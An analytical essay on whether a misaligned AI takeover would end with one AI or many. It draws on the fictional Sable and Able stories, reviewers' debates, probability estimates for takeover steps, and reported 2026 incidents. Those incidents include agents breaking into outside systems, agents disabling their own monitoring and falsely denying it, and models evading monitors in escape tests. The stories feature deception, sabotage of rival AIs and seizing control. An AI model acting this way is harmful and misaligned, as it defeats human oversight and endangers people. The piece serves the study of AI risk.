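The comparison fails if intelligence can overcome any other advantage. People swim worse than dolphins but can build submarines. An AI that could copy every rival's strategy and add some of its own might replace them all with specialised parts of itself. The world would still contain many kinds of AI, as a body contains many kinds of cell, but only one of them would choose its own goals. But some advantages are hard to copy, such as a president's command of the army, which an impostor would lack even if they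 knew everything the president knows.

Space could give one AI a second chance to pull ahead. A well-established colony in a distant region would be hard to conquer, so an AI could claim nearly everything beyond Earth without destroying its rivals if it kept them from launching probes. But it might have to block their launches for thousands or even millions of years while its own colonies became secure.

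In an online sequel to the Sable story, a contest between two equals still ends with one winner. Apex Innovations, always second to Galvanic, hears about Sable and rushes its own model, Able, into a 48-hour run on 180,000 GPUs. Able learns to break into almost any computer and designs tiny self-copying machines. It then discovers from Sable's report that Sable is afraid to build a successor. To keep Sable hesitating, Able feeds it false evidence that any successor will fail.

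Sable notices the intrusion but decides it has already lost the open race. It hides inside Able's growing network and steals computing power. The sequel has several alternative endings. In one, Able traps Sable in a simulated environment, and people live comfortably under Able's rule but may not build another AI. In another, Able cuts off Sable's electricity and, when people protest, puts the violent ones to sleep until only its most loyal subjects are awake. In a third, Able detects rival AIs elsewhere in the galaxy and freezes all life on Earth to free itself for that contest.

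Able and Sable have equal hardware and the same starting date, but Able wins because it can somehow expand its own mind without creating a successor with different goals. Sable waits because it can't do this safely. If Able had shared this problem, both might have spent years hiding, stealing, and sabotaging each other. If neither had faced it, the result could have depended on which company started its run an hour earlier.

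### Humans among many AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several AIs would be safer for humans than one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome when a single AI wins. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humans' side, and humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

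The benefit of having several AIs depends on their being independent. If each of 20 independent AIs has a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is about an 88% chance that at least one does. If all the developers use the same flawed method, there might instead be a 10% chance that all 20 do and a 90% chance that none does. Even if the AIs are independent, two friendly ones might not be able to protect anyone from the other 18.

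Wu went further, arguing that competition is better for humans in the best, worst and middle cases. In the worst case, every AI is indifferent to people, but one might still stop a rival from exterminating them if the rival would gain more from their deaths. He quoted a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman catches both. The rivalry protects humans only while the AIs find them useful or are too busy to attack them. In the battle-royale argument, the AIs may well kill the humans first and fight over the planet afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that a long war between AIs could kill human bystanders, and that one ruler could be a safer gamble if such wars were likely enough.

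Peace among the AIs would also bring dangers. In Bostrom's account of a multipolar economy, wages fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, which may be less than a person needs to live. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. The horse population later recovered to almost 10 million, mainly because people had grown rich enough to ride for pleasure, but AIs might not want humans for company.

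Unlike horses, people own property, so they could become enormously rich from investments even if nobody paid them to work. *Superintelligence 17* lists strong property rights among the assumptions behind this result. The AIs would have to keep respecting human claims to factories and land that they could easily take. They could also multiply until they ran short of resources themselves. With enough hardware, a population of programs that doubled every day would be about a billion times larger after a month, so it would quickly use up the hardware available.

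Competition could also weaken AIs that began with good intentions. Two AIs of equal size might each be able to double their resources every year by reinvesting all their income. If one spends a tenth of its income on helping people, it grows by only 90% a year, and after 50 years it is about a thirteenth the size of the other. A single friendly ruler would have no rival to keep up with.

A single ruler's mistakes would be much harder to correct than those of one AI among several. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* grants that many competing AIs would bring repeated takeover attempts and spread dangerous technology, but points out that central control could lock in bad values and create a single point of failure. Trying to establish that control could also start a war, because other nuclear powers might strike first if they thought one project was about to gain power over them. With several AIs,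 people could learn from one faulty model before building the next, unless the first had already done irreparable harm.

This doesn't make it wise to build more AIs in the hope that they will restrain one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that more projects shorten the lag between rivals, making a single winner less likely. But more projects also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable a dangerous one in time.

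## What these stories can count as evidence for

Nobody has seen an advanced AI defeat its rivals and take over the world, so the case for a single winner rests on general arguments and invented plots. A plot is a good answer to someone who can't imagine how an AI would do it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is, because the author decides whether the AI's sabotage of its rivals works. Another author could write an equally convincing story in which an engineer at a rival laboratory notices the sabotage early.

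### Knowing the ending but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the details of the Sable story as illustrations and predict only the ending. They compare this to a chess game against Stockfish, which you can be almost certain of losing even though you can't foresee Stockfish's moves. If you could foresee them, you would play as well as Stockfish does.

If they are right, showing that one of Sable's moves would fail is only weak evidence that Sable would fail overall. Perhaps Galvanic's security would have stopped Sable from stealing its own weights, but then Sable would have tried something else.

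This reasoning works in chess because people have measured the gap. Based on decades of games between players and engines, a top engine is roughly 800 Elo points stronger than the world champion, enough to score about 99% of the points. There are no such results for AIs against humanity, so people can only estimate that gap by argument.

Chess also gives both sides the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen will normally beat Stockfish, and humanity starts with nearly all the soldiers, factories and power stations. Much of the plot in these stories is about how an AI overcomes that handicap, so the plot details matter more than the chess comparison suggests.

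Yudkowsky has little patience with people who argue that the gap between an AI and humanity might be small. In his parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess player named Mr. Humman argues that a stronger player, Mr. Assi, can't be much better than he is. Mr. Assi may have played three times as many games, but the most important lessons come first, so he might be only 10% better at attacking two pieces at once with a knight. A young woman invites Mr. Humman to bet on a game between them, and he refuses. His refusal suggests that he doesn't believe his own argument, but it isn't evidence of how large the gap between an AI and humanity would be.

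Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim complete certainty even about the ending. *The title is reasonable* (Raymond Arnold, 2025) quotes their website, which compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. The warning is sensible even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

### When other engines are playing

If the human plays against ten engines in a contest that only one player can win, the human will still lose. But it is much harder to predict that Stockfish will win, because it also has to beat the other nine engines.

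| Stockfish's advantage over each rival | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of beating all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 2% |
| 400 points | 91% | 42% |
| 800 points | 99% | 91% |

These figures leave out draws, which are common between strong engines. Organisers of engine tournaments often impose lopsided openings because too many games from the normal starting position would end in draws. In a takeover story, a draw would be a balance in which no AI can remove the others. Rival AIs also don't have to take turns, so they could attack the leader together, or the leader could attack several at once.

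The chess comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that humans would lose to AIs than that one AI would beat the others. For one AI to win, it would have to be far ahead of the next best AI, not only far ahead of people. The frontier companies in 2026 are close together, so a single winner would need something like self-improvement to turn a 100-point advantage into an 800-point one before the others could respond.

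Yudkowsky and Soares need only the first claim. In *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that their book's argument doesn't depend on there being only one AI. He also agrees with another of its defenders that several AIs of similar power would make things more dangerous, because competition leaves developers less room for error and less time for safety.

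Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparison for slow AI progress even has several winners. They imagine people who try to enslave young dragons, and say that it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow. Once mature, the dragons will "look at each other and nod" and then roast their owners. They cooperate like the coalition in *AGI Ruin*, whereas Sable spends three years making sure it has no rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares could still predict that everyone would die even if every part of Sable's campaign against its competitors were unrealistic.

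### What the reviewers objected to

Scott Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought the Sable chapters sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", but wasn't sure whether the authors had written them badly or held different assumptions from his. Arnold replied that they had kept the science fiction to a minimum for a story about superintelligence. He said that Sable relies on technologies that have some existing counterpart, and that its abilities grow about as fast as current trends would suggest. He added that every view of the future is strange, since either long-running exponential trends suddenly stop or they continue and produce things nobody is ready for.

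One reader wasn't persuaded, because *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, also includes superintelligence and seemed to him more believable. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis while Galvanic's engineers are still impressed by modest theorems, so its abilities must have jumped a long way without anyone noticing. The reader also expected other AIs of similar ability to exist, especially since Sable stays at about the same level for so long, but no other AI does anything important in the story. A defender of the book answered that the AIs in the two stories face different problems. In *AI 2027*, people hand over power because they are racing China, whereas Sable has to defeat people who haven't handed it over, which takes more steps and makes for more drama.

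Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they based Sable's sudden jump during its 16-hour run on OpenAI's o3, which had just done surprisingly well on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. He thinks the field regularly takes steps of that size. The story's assumption that Sable has no close rivals has held up less well. OpenAI had already solved another Millennium problem by the time Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in reality, so an AI with Sable's gift for mathematics already had something close to an equal.

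The most hostile review is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize. They compare the book's method to theology, saying that it offers elaborate theories about beings that don't exist and no prediction that anyone could check beforehand. Their example is a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, and their harmless look doesn't rule that out, but it would be silly to believe it without specific evidence.

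Stories about hidden AIs are hard to test, because if an AI concealed itself perfectly until it won, the world beforehand would look just like a world with no such AI. But people can check some parts of these plots. In the Sable story, an AI gets into outside computers and avoids its makers' alarms years before it becomes superintelligent. If AIs became very capable and never did either of these things, even when they had the opportunity, the story would look less plausible. Early evidence will do little to settle the disagreement between people who expect powerful AI agents to take over and people who expect them to stay friendly, because both sides can expect much the same events until near the end.

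Yudkowsky and Soares cite real misbehaviour as evidence of "alien" drives, including an AI that threatened blackmail and another that called itself MechaHitler. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these vices are rare and recognizably human. That may make AIs seem less strange, but it is less reassuring about how they would treat their rivals. People sabotage competitors, start wars over succession and kill possible heirs, so an AI wouldn't need an alien mind to do what Sable does.

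Barnett and his co-authors also object to the idea that humanity gets only one try. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but couldn't take over the world, and that AIs should pass through a similar stage, in which people can find and correct problems. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger answers a similar argument by imagining a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. Even if the army grows slowly, testing the general while he is too weak to stage a coup won't reliably show what he will do once he is strong enough.

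This is a good reply if there is only one general. Rulers who fear a coup often keep a second armed force to watch the first, so each commander has to worry about the other. That doesn't protect the ruler if the commanders agree to get rid of him. A gradual increase in AI power likewise gives rival AIs time to develop, which could make a coup by any one of them harder.

In a short review on X, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that he thinks a misaligned AI takeover is an enormously important risk, but that the book's arguments disappointed him. His main complaint about the plot is that it skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He expects people to use each generation of AI to help align the next, and to learn a great deal on the way. Bensinger replied that the Sable story already has a slow takeoff, because Sable gets stuck near human level for years.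 He doesn't think the extra time would help much, and compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

In the discussion that followed, MacAskill gave a range of 1% to 40% for the risk of an AI takeover. He accepted that present work on alignment might be insufficient, but asked how anyone could be so confident of that. The Sable story can't justify that confidence, because it shows one way a slow takeoff could end badly, and someone who puts the risk at 10% already believes such ways exist.

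They also disagreed about whether a cautious AI would try to take over. MacAskill suggested that a misaligned AI might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Bensinger replied that seizing control is sometimes the less risky choice, because humans might build a bolder AI that threatens the first. In Bensinger's argument, a possible rival is the reason for the takeover, as in McCluskey's reading of U3.

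Several other reviewers would have preferred a weaker claim. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AIs, argues in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that the road to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk. Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible* (2025) that some of the book's examples "don't quite make sense". Discussing *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she says the book's case may be plausible without a radical jump in ability, but she can't see how it could be certain. Mowshowitz answers that even "slow" progress is now so fast that people will see plenty of warnings and still, in effect, have one chance. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but "not well developed", and notes that every chapter opens with a parable.

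### Chains and alternatives

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the story depends on a series of improbable events: AIs decide to build biological weapons, they blackmail anyone in their way, everyone gives in, and the authorities don't notice. Marcus argued that the chance of all of this happening must be small. Mowshowitz replied that the AI doesn't depend on every step, because it tries several things at once and has backup plans.

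They could both be right about different parts of the plot. For one AI to take over and stay in control, roughly six things have to happen:

1. The AI has goals that conflict with those of its makers.
2. It hides those goals until its makers can't stop it.
3. It gets hardware, money and helpers that its makers don't control.
4. It keeps the same goals as it becomes more capable.
5. Every rival AI loses, joins it or never gets finished.
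6. It can run power stations and factories without human workers.

If the six steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

But the AI may have several options within a step. Sable has at least five ways to get money and helpers, from befriending lonely users to supplying criminals. Suppose each has a 20% chance of giving it enough. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%. Arnold says the authors often rule out a few of the AI's options and then let it try all the rest.

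Sable can also use four kinds of sabotage against each competitor. If each kind independently has a 40% chance of stopping a competitor, there is an 87% chance that at least one works. But Sable has to stop every competitor, and its chance of doing that is 66% with three competitors and 43% with six. If step 5 has a 43% chance and the other steps stay at 80%, the chance of the whole takeover falls from 26% to 14%.

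This is why removing rivals belongs in the chain, even though the methods are alternatives. An AI that fails to get money by fraud can earn it instead, but if it fails to stop a laboratory in Beijing, it can't make up for that by stopping another in London.

A story can shorten this part of the chain in two ways. The AI can win so quickly that it faces only the rivals that already exist, as Clippy does in a week, or it can try to stop all its rivals with one action, as Sable does with the pandemic. Either way, the plot depends on one very powerful step instead of many modest ones.

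The calculations so far are right only if the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. An AI clever enough to deceive its makers is more likely to be clever enough for the other steps too. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 98% chance of success at each step, or weaker, with a 62% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all six succeed rises from 26% to about 47%. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of ignoring such connections and other routes to the same result.

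The same correction makes alternative routes look less useful, because a backup plan helps less when it fails for the same reason as the original. If careless and careful defenders are equally likely, and each of the five routes has a 38% chance of working against careless defenders and a 2% chance against careful ones, each route's average chance is still 20%. But the chance that at least one route works falls from 67% to about 50%.

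Optimistic stories also depend on chains of premises. Bensinger listed five that he thought MacAskill needed in order to be comfortable with the race to superintelligence, and doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident in all of them together. If the premises were independent, 90% confidence in the whole set would require about 98% confidence in each. MacAskill denied that he held this view, but the calculation applies to anyone who does.

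Having more rival AIs makes it more likely that at least one defeats humanity, but harder for any one of them to rule alone. If five independent AIs each have a 20% chance of permanently defeating humanity, there is a 67% chance that at least one does, but each would also have to remove the other four.

Mowshowitz mentions another shortcut, in which people put AI in charge without a pandemic or a plot. He reports that several readers thought the really absurd part of the Sable story was how hard Sable had to work. If people hand over power, steps 2 and 3 become much easier, but step 5 could become harder, because the United States, China and several companies would probably each hand power to their own AI.

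### The record of 2026

80,000 Hours has gathered evidence about how realistic the Sable story is. Its reading list covers self-improvement, a single run that produced a large gain in ability, biological risk, resistance to shutdown, awareness of being tested, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, and scheming. The list has no heading for sabotage of a competing AI or for one AI defeating another.

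The incidents of 2026 support some of the same steps. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

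By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one of the most serious, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

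These cases make it more credible that an AI would act on outside systems without permission, or interfere with the people watching it. They are weaker evidence for the long-term planning in the stories. Sable breaks into computers because it wants to control the future, while these agents mostly seem to have been trying to finish a task. OpenAI said the interference with its monitoring might have been harmless over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

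The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) bears more directly on concealment. The institute found that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. It also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones.

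Similarly, Galvanic's alarms fail because they can't interpret Sable's new internal language. The report makes that part of the plot more plausible, along with the inscrutable reasoning in Clymer's story. But a treacherous turn depends on both what a model can do and what it would choose to do. The institute had asked its models to escape, so its results show only what they can do.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* proposes that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. By that standard, unauthorized break-ins and interference with monitoring now qualify, though they didn't when the essay appeared in November 2025. Removing a rival AI still doesn't qualify, because none of these disclosures describes one AI destroying, sabotaging or absorbing another to stop it from competing. The closest case is the interference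 with OpenAI's monitoring, but a monitor oversees an AI rather than competing with it.

AI has been used on the defending side at least once, when a Chinese model helped to protect Hugging Face in July 2026. That is only a small example, but in 2025 Bensinger had dismissed the hope that good AIs would restrain bad ones as something that happened only in stories about the future. The record contains no case of an AI eliminating its rivals.

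The absence of a known case in which an AI sabotaged a rival is only weak evidence that it won't happen. Today's AIs may have little to gain from stopping a competitor, and a well-hidden attack on a training run would look like an ordinary failure. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object to explanations like the second one because they let the lack of evidence fit the story. Companies could make such attacks easier to detect by comparing their records of failed training runs, but they would have to show those records to their main competitors.
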